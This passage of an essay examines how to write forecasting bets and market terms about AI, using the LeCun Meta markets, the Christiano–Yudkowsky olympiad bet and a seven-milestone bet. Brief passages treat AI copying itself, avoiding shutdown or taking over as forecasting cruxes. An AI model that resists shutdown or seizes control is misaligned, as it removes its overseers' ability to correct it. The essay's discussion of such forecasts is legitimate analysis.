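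The population here is workers in the United States. If Dora and Finn don't specify it, Dora can point to one country and Finn to another. Parallel Forecast gives the example of a question about whether speech recognition is better than human transcription. If a journal article finds that the software is better in a few domains and worse in most, nobody knows how to resolve the question.

Deadlines can be ambiguous. "By 2029" can mean before the year starts or before it ends. In July 2024, Manifold changed the original "by 2025" in the title of its market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* to "by the end of 2025". Time zones can also matter. Metaculus assumes Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) unless the author chooses another time zone. If someone in California leaves a job at 5 p.m. on 31 December, it is already 1 a.m. on 1 January in UTC.

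For a source, Dora and Finn choose the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes a yearly estimate of the number of customer service representatives. Without a named source, each could cite whichever report suited them. They should also check that the figures exist, since Adler found one chatbot writing questions that needed exact casualty counts. A Metaculus checklist advises against terms that depend on somebody saying particular words, such as a losing candidate conceding. People under pressure choose vague words, and then everyone argues about whether they count. (Predictions about scientists' beliefs are exposed to similar trouble, and Rohin Shah's survey question, which comes up later, has an ambiguity of its own.)

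The terms also need to cover edge cases. Astral Codex Ten discusses a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would be out of power, which could resolve to yes if something "prevented" him from fulfilling his duties. It is unclear whether being stuck in a broken lift for half an hour would count. Any one such accident is unlikely, but thousands of markets resolve every month, so at least one will probably depend on something like it. For Dora and Finn, the most likely problem is that the Bureau redefines the occupation.

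The terms also need to name a judge, because otherwise the loser has to concede. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve questions, and the site normally rejects a question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve. The source used to decide the outcome may also disappear. Orrery's *Will Meta have a #1 AI model by June 30?* relies on a public leaderboard. If the leaderboard goes offline, the market stays open until it returns, and if it never returns, another credible source is used. If a Metaculus question has no such provision, the site tries to find an equivalent source, but it may have to leave the question unscored.

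Dora and Finn's finished terms might read:

> The number of customer service representatives employed in the United States in May 2029, as first published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, is no more than half the number for May 2025. If the Bureau has redefined the occupation, an economist we both name today will estimate the figure on the old definition. If the Bureau has not published a figure by 31 December 2030, UTC, the bet is off.

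Anyone can judge this once the Bureau publishes its figures, well after May 2029. But Finn could lose because companies moved the work to Manila, with no AI involved. To rule that out, the economist would have to do a research project on why each job disappeared.

### Whether Yann LeCun would keep his job

A trader who thought Yann LeCun was not doing well as Meta's chief AI scientist opened the Manifold market *Will Yann LeCun remain chief AI scientist at Meta until 2026?* It would resolve to no if LeCun left before 1 January 2026, or if his position was "very clearly superseded (or demoted in significance)", for example because Meta announced a new AI lead and he stayed on as a figurehead.

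The creator presumably added that clause because a company can sideline a famous scientist without taking away the title. Meta then reorganised in a way that partly fitted the clause. In June 2025 it invested $14.3 billion in the data-labelling firm Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun had reported to the chief product officer, Chris Cox, but according to Fortune (2025) he now reported to Wang. Meta also named Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of the new division. Briefly's *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun clarifies his role* quotes a post in which LeCun responded that he was chief scientist of FAIR, Meta's long-term research lab, and that "My role and FAIR's mission are unchanged." In August the new division absorbed FAIR.

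The creator first considered whether Wang had superseded LeCun, but Wang had replaced LeCun's boss and was doing a different job. The creator also admitted to having misunderstood LeCun's role, since LeCun may have been more of a figurehead from the start. In that case, part of the clause's example was already true when the market opened. Zhao was a better candidate, because the creator knew of no chief scientist at Meta who ranked above LeCun before 2025, and now there seemed to be one. A trader objected that LeCun reported to Wang and not to Zhao, so the two scientists were equals, and that the matter was hardly clear to an outsider.

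The words "very clearly" made this worse. Without them, the creator would probably have ruled no during 2025. The creator took them to mean clear to someone who had studied the facts, but that doesn't settle when it had to be clear. Press reports made LeCun's loss of influence more obvious during the year, and the creator thought that with more research a ruling might have been possible in November or December. But the market stayed open, and one trader reasonably took this as a sign that the date was what mattered and bet on that basis.

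The date was uncertain too. Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) reported that LeCun told staff in a memo on 19 November that he would leave at the end of the year. A trader said that a post on Meta's internal network gave his last day as 2 January, and offered to get a screenshot from a friend there. The creator would not rely on unsubstantiated claims, but noted that LeCun's LinkedIn profile listed the job as ending in "Jan 2026". Evidence that he had stayed out of the office and given up his badge and laptop by 31 December would probably have been enough to resolve the question as no. Another trader asked about pay that ended at 23:59 on 31 December.

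On 11 January 2026 the creator was leaning towards no because of Zhao, but was still inviting evidence. The price was 95% for yes, which left only a 5% chance of a no for any reason, whether an early departure or a demotion. Most traders seem to have been forecasting the date. The creator recalled that people had at first thought the terms unambiguous, and admitted to "really, really kicking myself" for not having written better ones.

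Two separate questions would have avoided most of this. The first is whether LeCun would still be a Meta employee at midnight Pacific time at the start of 2026, judged by the departure date he or Meta gave or, if neither gave one, by the month on his LinkedIn profile. The second is whether Meta would by then have named anyone else chief scientist of an organisation that included FAIR. On the facts as the creator gave them, the answer to both would be yes.

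### One departure and five markets

Other people had been running markets on LeCun's departure from Meta. Kalshi's would resolve to yes if LeCun "announces" before 1 January 2026 that he is leaving, according to the data firm Quiver Quantitative. Polymarket's terms, as shown on Struct, a site that displays its trades, counted either an actual end to his employment or an official announcement that he was leaving, whenever the departure took effect. The creator of Manifold's *LeCun to leave Meta in 2025* clarified that only the actual departure counted, and that a last day of 31 December would count as leaving in 2025. A trader known as Bayesian ran another market on Manifold.

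| Market | What decided it | Result or last price |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | An announcement in 2025 | Yes, according to traders on Manifold |
| Polymarket | A departure or an announcement in 2025 | 99.9 cents for yes |
| Manifold, "LeCun to leave Meta in 2025" | An actual departure in 2025 | 68% for yes |
| Manifold, Bayesian's market | LeCun being "out of Meta" by the end of 2025 | Void, according to traders |
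| Manifold, "remain chief AI scientist" | Keeping the post, and not being very clearly superseded | 95% for yes, with the creator leaning towards no |

One trader noticed that Kalshi's terms depended on the announcement of LeCun's departure and bet yes there and no on Manifold's departure market, expecting to win both. Someone comparing the prices without reading the terms might have concluded that the two crowds disagreed about LeCun. Even professionals can treat the announcement as the departure. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*, an analysis of his new company, dates his departure from Meta to November 2025.

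### The letter and the purpose

Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, distinguishes two ways terms can fail. They can be ambiguous, which leaves it unclear how to rule, or they can be clear but misaligned, meaning they don't match what the person asking wanted to know.

Gil's example of misalignment is a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The terms required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched the missile, but the Department declined to discuss it because the details were secret, so the market resolved to no. The traders who had correctly predicted the launch lost their money. Gil points out that people who wanted the forecast still did fairly well, because traders had been predicting whether there would be a launch. If traders had foreseen the Department's silence, they would have been predicting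 whether it would confirm a launch, and the price would have been much less useful.

In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. As the date approached, they realized they had not defined "regularly", "restaurant" or "sell". It was unclear, for example, whether a test kitchen that initially gave its food away would count. They appointed an arbiter, who made a ruling but was not certain it was right.

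Strict terms leave a judge little room for error, but they also make it hard to rescue the question when something unexpected happens. They may also encourage quibbling. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* describes "dispute hunting", in which traders challenge a result that everyone can see, on the grounds that the official source has not yet published it in the required form. Loose terms let a good judge rule on what people meant, but the result then depends on how good the judge is.

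Resolution of the Manifold market *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?* depended on whether Eliezer Yudkowsky judged open-source models' superiority "decisively clear" at the end of 2025. That wording is no more precise than "very clearly superseded", but traders knew who would decide, and the market resolved to no on 1 January. It probably helped that the answer wasn't close.

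Both kinds of failure reduce what an onlooker can learn. Suppose view A gives an event an 80% chance, view B gives it 20%, and A's figure is the right one. With perfect terms, the onlooker expects

0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits

of evidence for A. Now suppose the terms are so loose that in 30% of cases the ruling is a coin toss. The chance of a yes ruling becomes 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71% on view A and 29% on view B, and the expected evidence falls to 0.54 bits. Strict terms that give the wrong answer 15% of the time lead to exactly the same 71% and 29%. So it makes sense to tighten terms only while each additional rule removes more bad rulings than it creates.

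### What the remedies cost

The usual remedy for loose terms is to name an arbiter. The drawback is that forecasters must predict the arbiter's ruling as well as the event, which many find dull, and some will worry about an arbiter who has a stake in the result. Zvi, who publishes house rules for his own markets, tells traders to "Know your judge." Metaculus appoints Resolution Councils, which are individuals or small groups with authority to rule, but only for questions that might be among the top 1% in impact. Polymarket can put disputes to a vote. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes one such dispute, over whether opening the company's US platform to a few testers meant that it had gone "live".

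Written clarifications do little harm when they come early, but later ones move money between people who read the original terms differently. Polymarket Guide describes a Polymarket dispute over a chief executive whom the company had placed on leave, in which an official clarification cut the price of yes shares from 90 cents to 55. A holding of 1,000 shares lost $350 in value, although nothing about the executive had changed. Metaculus therefore prefers to clarify questions that opened recently. Manifold is more relaxed about timing, and in *Guidance for running a market* it expects creators to clarify terms that are vague or that events have made outdated.

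Another option is to ask several versions of a question. Gil cites the research centre CSET, which asked forecasters about several precisely defined proxies for what it cared about. This spreads forecasters' attention more thinly, and they may find each proxy less interesting than the original question. The approach works best when someone plans the versions together. If the same person had opened one market on LeCun's announcement and another on his departure, with matching terms, the gap between the prices would have shown how long traders expected him to stay after announcing.

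The last resort is to void the question. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the terms don't cover them. The dispute over LeCun's last day looks like the first sort of problem, and the dispute over Zhao like the second. Either way nobody gets a score, so forecasters have wasted their work, and the prospect of this puts them off doubtful questions. The market platform Augur let traders insure themselves by buying a contract that paid out if a question proved invalid. Gil warns that such a contract could also reward people for writing invalid questions on purpose. Scammers had already profited from invalid questions in an older version of Augur.

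Voiding a market on Manifold also takes back profits that traders have already cashed out. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten quotes a notice in which Manifold said that creators could no longer void markets in the typical case. The commenter was unhappy because conditional markets ("If I read this book, will I like it?") need voiding whenever the condition fails. A trader in Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* thinks that a demand for a void is a strong sign against granting one.

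An onlooker can expect to learn more if the judge voids a disputed case than if the judge rules arbitrarily. In the example above, voiding the 30% of cases that would have come down to a coin toss gives 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 bits of expected evidence, compared with 0.54 bits if the judge rules on them. An onlooker who reads the dispute and ignores the ruling also gets 0.84 bits. Two people with a private bet can keep their stakes if it is voided, so a clause that calls the bet off in defined circumstances has very little downside for them.

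### Questions that cost too much to resolve

Some questions are clear enough but would take a lot of work to answer. Nuño Sempere and colleagues met many of these in 2023 when they compiled *AI safety forecasting questions* for Open Philanthropy. They marked some of their most important questions as suitable for a forecasting tournament and others as impossible or too difficult to resolve, but called the boundary "fairly arbitrary". The boundary also depends on the platform, since Metaculus requires rigorous terms and Manifold accepts almost anything.

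The tournament questions included how much computation per dollar Nvidia's most advanced chip would offer in 2025, which someone can calculate by looking up the chip's performance and price. The other group included how much the US government would spend in total on training AI models between 2024 and 2040, and the same figure for China. One noted difficulty was that China mixes state and private enterprise and would probably not disclose its spending. But the tournament group also included the number of working hours that people would spend overseeing AI models, which would surely need its own survey.

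They often relied on a "resolution council", a panel that would give its best estimate where no published figure existed. This makes many more questions resolvable, provided that someone is willing to do the work. Their definition of automated labour shows how much that might be. A judge takes all the hours people worked in 2023, along with what those hours were meant to produce, and estimates how many hours the same output, or a close substitute, would need in the later year:

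share automated = 1 − (hours needed later ÷ hours worked in 2023).

They illustrated the idea with secretarial work in 1960. People now write their own emails instead of dictating letters, so perhaps 5 hours of secretarial work are needed today for every 100 in 1960, which makes the work 95% automated. They also counted ordering screens at McDonald's as automation, although the screens don't do exactly what a waiter does. They acknowledged that a question using this definition might need a small research project to resolve, which would take far longer than Metaculus' 15 minutes. But the definition is much closer to what people mean when they argue about automation than a count of job losses is. Dora and Finn's question is easy to resolve mainly because it avoids this work.

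### Whether anyone can judge that AI "could take over"

For some milestones, no amount of research may be enough to judge whether they have been reached. In 2026, for example, the philosopher Toby Ord published a forecast of transformative AI with a median of 2038. He used the term loosely for the point at which AI changes civilisation, such as when it could take over from humanity if misaligned, has made half of people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the pace of technological progress.

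A commenter objected that these milestones differ a lot from one another and that each is vague. The commenter did not know how to define "could take over" in a way that could be tested, and expected people to argue for years about whether AI had reached that point, as they already do about AGI. It is equally unclear when an unemployed person becomes permanently unemployable.

Ord accepted that the milestones were vague and might not be reached together, but knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose of estimating the deadline for useful work on AI risk. If forecasters use a checkable event, such as AI being able to do 99% of remote jobs, they must also forecast how that event relates to the deadline. They also get stuck considering the last 1% of jobs, some of which people may keep because the law requires someone to be responsible, which has little to do with whether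 AI is dangerous.

Ord drew a comparison with hikers who see a mountain rising into cloud. They can usefully talk about being inside the cloud while they plan the route, and they rope themselves together for it, but once they are inside, they can't say when they entered.

This seems right for planning. Ord's 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100, so a dispute over two or three years at the boundary would hardly change anyone's plans. But a bet needs a ruling on a particular day, and the case may be borderline on that day.

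"Could take over" is also hard to judge because it describes an ability. If AI does take over, nobody will be left to settle the bet, and if it doesn't, people can still disagree about whether it could have. Sempere and colleagues had a similar problem with a question about how much takeover risk would come from the first training run of a given size. They wrote that a council could resolve it, but that this would rather defeat the point, since the council might know no more than the forecasters.

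Two people who disagree about AI takeover can bet instead on a finding by a named evaluator. One crux in the adversarial collaboration, for example, was whether METR would report AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown. That question has a date and a source, but the two people would still have to agree on how much evidence the finding would provide about takeover. They can also ask a panel to vote on whether AI could take over, but then they are forecasting expert opinion.

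## Testing on one event: the Mathematical Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky's only formal bet was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems. Markers give each written proof up to 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. Roughly the top 8% win gold. Gold usually takes five complete solutions, but Epoch AI (2025) noted that four had been enough in three of the previous ten years.

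### How a gold medal came to stand for the dispute

In 2021 Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether there was anything theorem-proving AI should not be able to do within five years. Yudkowsky suspected the field was waiting for a key idea, and said he would not be surprised by shocking headlines in 2023 and an olympiad gold in 2024. Christiano thought gold was "significantly more than 5 years away", and soon gave it less than a 4% chance of happening by the end of 2025. Metaculus forecasters gave it about 8%. Yudkowsky doubled that and said his own probability was at least 16%.

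Christiano had been at the olympiad in 2008 and was relying partly on memory, so he looked through the exams from ten recent years. He thought a machine gold was unlikely in four of those years and tough but possible in another four, and he could imagine one in the remaining two. Contestants had won gold by solving only four problems more often than he remembered, and a machine that failed one year could try again the next. He raised his estimate to 8%.

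He was more confident that AI would fail on the hardest problems, especially one-off puzzles that no standard method fits. A machine might win gold by brute force in an easy year without solving any of those. So he added a separate prediction, giving AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem on the exam.

### The terms

Christiano published both predictions in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The stake was "epistemic credit", meaning how much weight onlookers should give each man's views, and no money changed hands.

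| Event, at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| An AI built before the contest wins gold | 8% | 16% |
| An AI built before the contest solves the hardest problem | 4% | No figure |

Christiano would have preferred to pick the hardest problem after seeing the exam, but thought it better to commit to a procedure. Problem 6 would count as the hardest unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, problems about counting and arrangement). In either case, problem 3 would count instead.

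Readers criticised this pair of numbers for opposite reasons. One thought AI was more likely to solve the hardest problem than to win gold, because the organisers choose problems that are hard for people, and a machine might solve one in a single line. A former silver medallist thought gold was much more likely, and pointed out that a specialised program could have scored 35 points in 2015 without coming close to solving problem 6.

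The two men based the conditions of their bet on the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing proposal to build an AI that could win gold. Its rules give the AI the same time as a human contestant and no partial credit, but set no limit on computing power. They also require the AI to be open source and publicly released before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make the prediction fail even if the ability existed. He did not want to forecast whether a company would release its model. Christiano did not expect a company to do so and did not care about the rule, so they dropped it.

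Yudkowsky and Christiano left one difference in wording unresolved. Yudkowsky had referred to the ability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had referred to an AI built before the contest. The Manifold market on the bet would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, and one trader complained that this tilted it towards yes. Others argued about whether a laboratory could win the bet by testing a new model on the 2024 paper. Christiano told traders that at that point he would count only the 2025 contest.

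Shortly before that contest, Christiano posted a much longer set of rules on Manifold. They required the software to be written, the computers built and the version to enter chosen by 15 July. The AI could draft many proofs but had to choose one to submit. A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best, but a hundred companies could each make one. Proofs could be in ordinary prose or a formal language. Christiano said he would have put the probability at 10% if AI could have attempted the 2025 paper until December. If Yudkowsky claimed victory because of a success in those extra months, Christiano would not call the claim crazy, but would conclude that they had been predicting different events.

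### What each result would be worth

A gold medal had a probability of 16% on Yudkowsky's view and 8% on Christiano's, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2, or one bit, in Yudkowsky's favour. Four years without a gold would have given a ratio of 0.92/0.84 ≈ 1.10, or 0.13 bits, in Christiano's favour. An onlooker who started at even odds would be 67% confident in Yudkowsky's view after a gold, but only 52% confident in Christiano's after four years without one.

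The payoffs are lopsided because both men thought gold unlikely. For the same reason, neither could expect to learn much. On Yudkowsky's probability, the expected evidence in his favour was

0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits,

and on Christiano's, the expected evidence in *his* favour was about 0.04. They would have needed at least 20 independent bets like this to expect a single bit. Christiano said he would have liked a bigger portfolio, and would also have liked to be nearer 50% himself, with Yudkowsky taking the more unusual position.

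Yudkowsky put the probability at "at least" 16%, but he could have received more credit for a gold by naming a higher figure. Christiano encouraged him to do so if he believed one. At 30%, Yudkowsky would have gained 1.9 bits from a gold and lost 0.4 bits if there was none. He did not revise his figure, so Christiano treated his prediction as exactly 16%.

One commenter translated the bet into money. Each man starts with $1,000, and Christiano risks $333 to win $37. If there is a gold, Yudkowsky ends with $1,333 and Christiano with $667, the ratio of 2 to 1. If there is no gold, Christiano ends with $1,037 and Yudkowsky with $963. The break-even probability for gold is 10%, which is between their figures, so both should have been happy with these stakes.

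### July 2025

Students sat the 2025 papers on 15 and 16 July. The Manifold price had been around 85% earlier in the year but had fallen to 45% a few days before the exam. On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems. In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), OpenAI said that the model worked within the time limits, without tools or the internet, and that three former medallists had marked its proofs. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same result for a version of its Gemini model, which the olympiad's own markers had graded. Both systems scored 35, the threshold for gold.

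Neither solved problem 6. In 2025 problem 3 was number theory and problem 6 was combinatorics, so problem 6 should have been the hardest under Christiano's rule. He was right about that, although he was wrong about the medal.

His rule also mattered in 2024, when AlphaProof, a specialised DeepMind system, and a second program for geometry together scored 28 points. Problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the second exception applied and problem 3 counted as the hardest. AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3. If Christiano had written only "problem 6", he would have had to rely on the time limit, since AlphaProof took days.

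The two results are hard to score together because Yudkowsky never gave a probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Suppose that any AI able to solve it would also win gold. Christiano's probability for what happened, a gold without the hardest problem, was then 8% − 4% = 4%. Yudkowsky's was 16% − *h*, where *h* is his unstated probability for the hardest problem. If *h* was 4%, Yudkowsky's probability was three times Christiano's, which gives him an advantage of 1.6 bits. The advantage falls to one bit if *h* was 8% and to zero if it was 12%. In 2021 Christiano guessed that Yudkowsky would give a gold-winning AI at least an even chance of solving all six problems. If that guess was right, *h* was at least 8% and Yudkowsky's advantage is at most one bit.

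The ruling depended only on the medal. After OpenAI's announcement, a commenter on the bet thought the result did not yet meet the agreed standard but was close to a win for Yudkowsky, and the market jumped to 93%. The market then resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. Yudkowsky had told traders on Manifold that he expected he and Christiano would work out how the debate had settled, but under the market's terms Christiano's confirmation was enough.

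The market *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* had the opposite result. It would resolve to yes if either the original Grand Challenge or a related prize showed that an AI had won, but its yes shares ended up trading at a tenth of a cent. Neither winning model was open source, and both wrote in prose, while the Grand Challenge requires formal proofs.

The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results carelessly. Students would also do much better, he wrote, if they had several days, worked as a team, submitted only their best attempt, or could withdraw without anyone knowing they had entered. Tao declined to comment on any result whose methods the company had not disclosed in advance. Christiano's rules already covered the time limit and the choice of a best attempt. They let companies leave failures unreported, but this did not affect the outcome because he had bet on whether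 any AI would succeed.

### What Christiano had said he would learn

In 2022 Christiano wrote down how an AI winning gold would change his views. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes powerful very suddenly, would rise from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would also suspect that he had been too confident about the future in general. He would move in the same direction, but somewhat less far, if AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

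The first change implies a likelihood ratio of 2 and the second a ratio of about 2.3, so he was treating the medal as one bit of evidence on the first question and slightly more on the second. To be consistent, he should have planned to lower both probabilities slightly if there was no gold. With an 8% chance of gold, the 25% should fall to 23.7% and the 30% to 28.3%.

He also listed limits on what he could learn from the result. He had never worked on theorem proving and was testing an intuition. Few people had invested in the field, so there was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and a surprise there would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded, economically important fields.

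A reader also objected to the one bit of credit, arguing that neither man had put much effort into the question, so a gold should raise Yudkowsky's standing by a factor of more like 1.05 than 2. Christiano largely agreed, because the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people wanted to know whose picture of AI was right. He moved his original advice about doubling Yudkowsky's weight into a footnote and no longer recommended it. This seems right to me. The two numbers do imply one bit, but they were only loosely connected to the theories behind them.

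By July 2025 Christiano had a partial explanation for his low figure. He wrote that people tend to overestimate how hard the tasks in their own field are, and that Yudkowsky had picked out the forecast he disagreed with most. He also acknowledged that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

### Whether the medal was news

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the contest happened to be a poor test. It uses US team coach Evan Chen's difficulty ratings, in which higher numbers mean harder problems.

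| Problem | Field | Difficulty | Solved by both AI systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

The five Olympiad problems that the new systems solved were all easier than two that AI had already solved. Gemini had solved a US contest problem rated 30 for difficulty in May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The sixth Olympiad problem was harder than any AI had solved before. The exam had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so it could not show whether the systems had improved within that range. Since 2000, only one other Olympiad exam has had five problems rated 25 or below.

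The proofs did not look especially inventive either. On problem 1, people can see that removing a line from one side of a triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Chen's solution covers this step in a sentence, while the AI systems used paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability. The models had only one submission per problem and no program could check their prose, yet all five proofs had no logical gaps.

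The same Epoch writer's forecasts from before the contest complicate the argument. The writer gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, nearly all of it from scenarios in which the medal would show little, but only a 5% chance that a general language model would solve problem 3 or 6, or produce a truly creative solution. Two such models solved problem 3. The writer could fairly reply that this problem 3 was unusually easy, as more than 15% of contestants solved it. But the writer also admitted not having expected language models to get this good at proofs so soon.

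The day after DeepMind's announcement, Zvi argued in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) that the method mattered more than the medal. A year earlier, DeepMind had needed a system built for formal mathematics, but OpenAI now said it had used general techniques that should help with other tasks whose answers are hard to check. Some readers distrusted the company's frequent use of the word "general", and nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the model.

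Other people argued about whether anyone should have been surprised. One commenter said the medal shouldn't have changed the views of anybody who had been paying attention. Another replied that knowing something will happen eventually is different from knowing it will happen that July, and that the market had been at only about 40%. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, even Alex Wei of OpenAI recalls thinking, on joining the company, that a gold in 2025 was really unlikely.

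Much of this disagreement comes from comparing the result with expectations from different dates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gave gold 8% in 2022 loses 3.6 bits, and one who gave it 45% in July 2025 loses 1.2. About two thirds of the surprise therefore came before the contest began, much of it presumably with AlphaProof in 2024. Epoch AI was asking what people learned in July 2025 that they had not known in May. The bet compared two forecasts from early 2022, so it doesn't matter for the bet which month the news came in.

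### Gradual or sudden

Some details of the result fit Yudkowsky's picture. According to OpenAI's Noam Brown, a small team had taken an idea that few people believed in and got a result that surprised many of the company's own researchers. Other details fit Christiano's. The best score rose from 28 to 35 in a year, and two companies reached 35 in the same week by somewhat different methods, as one would expect in a crowded field. (The tie is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Because of the gap in difficulty, any system that could reliably solve problems rated 25 but not 50 would have scored exactly 35.)

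The length of the problems can also be read both ways. Wei described progress from tasks that take a top human about six seconds to tasks that take one minute, then ten, then a hundred. The trend is exponential and steady, but a steady trend in one measure can still produce abrupt changes in what AI can do. In July 2025 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard called it an open question whether machines that solve school-level problems would become useful in research. Another mathematician, Daniel Litt, said it was obvious that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not clearly on the horizon. Sixteen months later, Alpöge released the proof he had found with Claude.

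The proof answers Buzzard's question, and it came much sooner than many mathematicians expected. It adds less to the score between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Their forecasts made the proof worth between a quarter of a bit and one bit, and we can't simply add that to the bit from the olympiad, because anyone too pessimistic about AI in one part of mathematics was probably too pessimistic about the other for the same reasons.

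Both results also concern mathematics, while Christiano's gradualism is mainly a claim about the economy. He had said in 2021 that a gold medal could come well before AI had a massive economic effect. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he offered a second bet that would have tested his view more directly. He gave a 25% chance to four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky could win before 2045 only if the world was so close to ending that four more years of growth were impossible. Christiano called this unsatisfying, and they never settled on terms.

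## Testing on several milestones: the seven-item bet of 2022

Christiano wished he had bet Yudkowsky on more than one event. A single event can happen or not for reasons that have little to do with the dispute, such as the unusual mix of problems at the 2025 olympiad. Betting on how many of several milestones AI will reach reduces the role of luck. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two forecasters who later worked together at Epoch AI, offered a bet of this kind in April 2022. They would win if AI reached no more than one of seven milestones by the deadline, and lose otherwise.

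### How doubtful milestones add up

Suppose each of the seven has the same probability *p* and they are independent. The chance that AI reaches at least two is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁷ − 7*p*(1 − *p*)⁶.

At *p* = 25%, the chance that no milestones happen is 13% and the chance of exactly one is 31%, so the chance of two or more is 56%. Someone who thinks each milestone is three times as likely to fail as to happen should therefore expect to lose an even-odds bet that fewer than two will happen. They would expect to break even if they gave each milestone a chance of about 23%.

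Milestones in AI are not independent, though. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast, which gives each milestone a 45% chance, or slow, which gives each 5%. Each still has a 25% chance overall. But the chance of two or more is 90% in the fast case and 4% in the slow one, which averages to 47%. If all seven stood or fell together it would be 25%. So at these probabilities, correlation helps the person who is betting on few successes. (With less likely milestones it can do the reverse. At 10% each, independence gives 15%, while an even mix of 19% and 1% gives 20%.)

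Unequal difficulty can hurt that person badly. If two milestones have an 80% chance each and the other five have 5% each, the average chance is only 26%, but the chance that at least two are met is 71%. Adding very hard milestones to such a list makes it look more demanding but hardly changes the odds.

### The offer

The bet was a response to *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). (EA, or effective altruism, is a movement whose members fund and do a lot of work on AI risk.) After a week of striking papers, including one on Google's language model PaLM, the post's author thought there was a more than 30% chance that AI was 3 to 7 years from "extremely dangerous levels of capability", and wanted a campaign among AI experts for limits on computing power.

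Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called this claim strongly overstated and worried that it would push the movement's leaders into something hasty. They offered to bet up to $1,000 on these milestones:

| Milestone | What would count |
|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects | More than 80% in every subject |
| A very large training run | More than 10³⁰ arithmetical operations, or $1 billion at cloud-computing prices, for one model |
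| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | More than 90%, without a calculator |
| APPS, a set of programming problems | More than 80% of the competition-level problems, with one program each that passes every test |
| Mathematical Olympiad | A gold medal under Christiano's rules |
| Washing up | A robot that washes dishes in an ordinary dishwasher and puts them away, in under 120% of the human time, with errors in fewer than 1% of tests |
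| Driving | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles for Tesla's self-driving system, according to a Tesla document |

Takers could choose between two deadlines. The odds were even for 1 January 2026, and Tomás B. staked $500 against $500. The odds were 3 to 1 in Barnett and Besiroglu's favour for 1 January 2030, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500. Barnett and Besiroglu needed a 25% chance of winning the later bet to break even. Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose it, but he took it because he thought his chance was somewhat better than 25%.

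The retracted post's writer withdrew its call for a fire alarm the day after the bet was offered, but did not withdraw the probability it gave for roughly human-level AI. The writer thought only MMLU, APPS and perhaps the two mathematics milestones on the list were likely to be met.

One commenter pointed out that the bets did not contradict the post. Somebody could put the chance of dangerous AI by 2029 at 30%, put the chance of AI reaching two of these milestones by 2030 at 60%, and sensibly turn down a bet that breaks even at 75%. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so a person who gave AGI 30% should give them far more. That is true, but it doesn't establish how much more. The offer would have been a better test if Barnett and Besiroglu had asked the post's author how likely AI was to reach two of the seven, and had bet against that number.

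Barnett was later surprised that so few people had accepted, and a reader wondered whether people believed their own short timelines. We can't learn much about that from the offer, because two stakes of $500 used up the whole $1,000 and at least two other readers had wanted to bet.

### Two early concessions

In June 2022, Google's Minerva model scored over 50% on MATH. Barnett then put his chance of winning at about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, which were the break-even probabilities. By November he thought he would probably lose.

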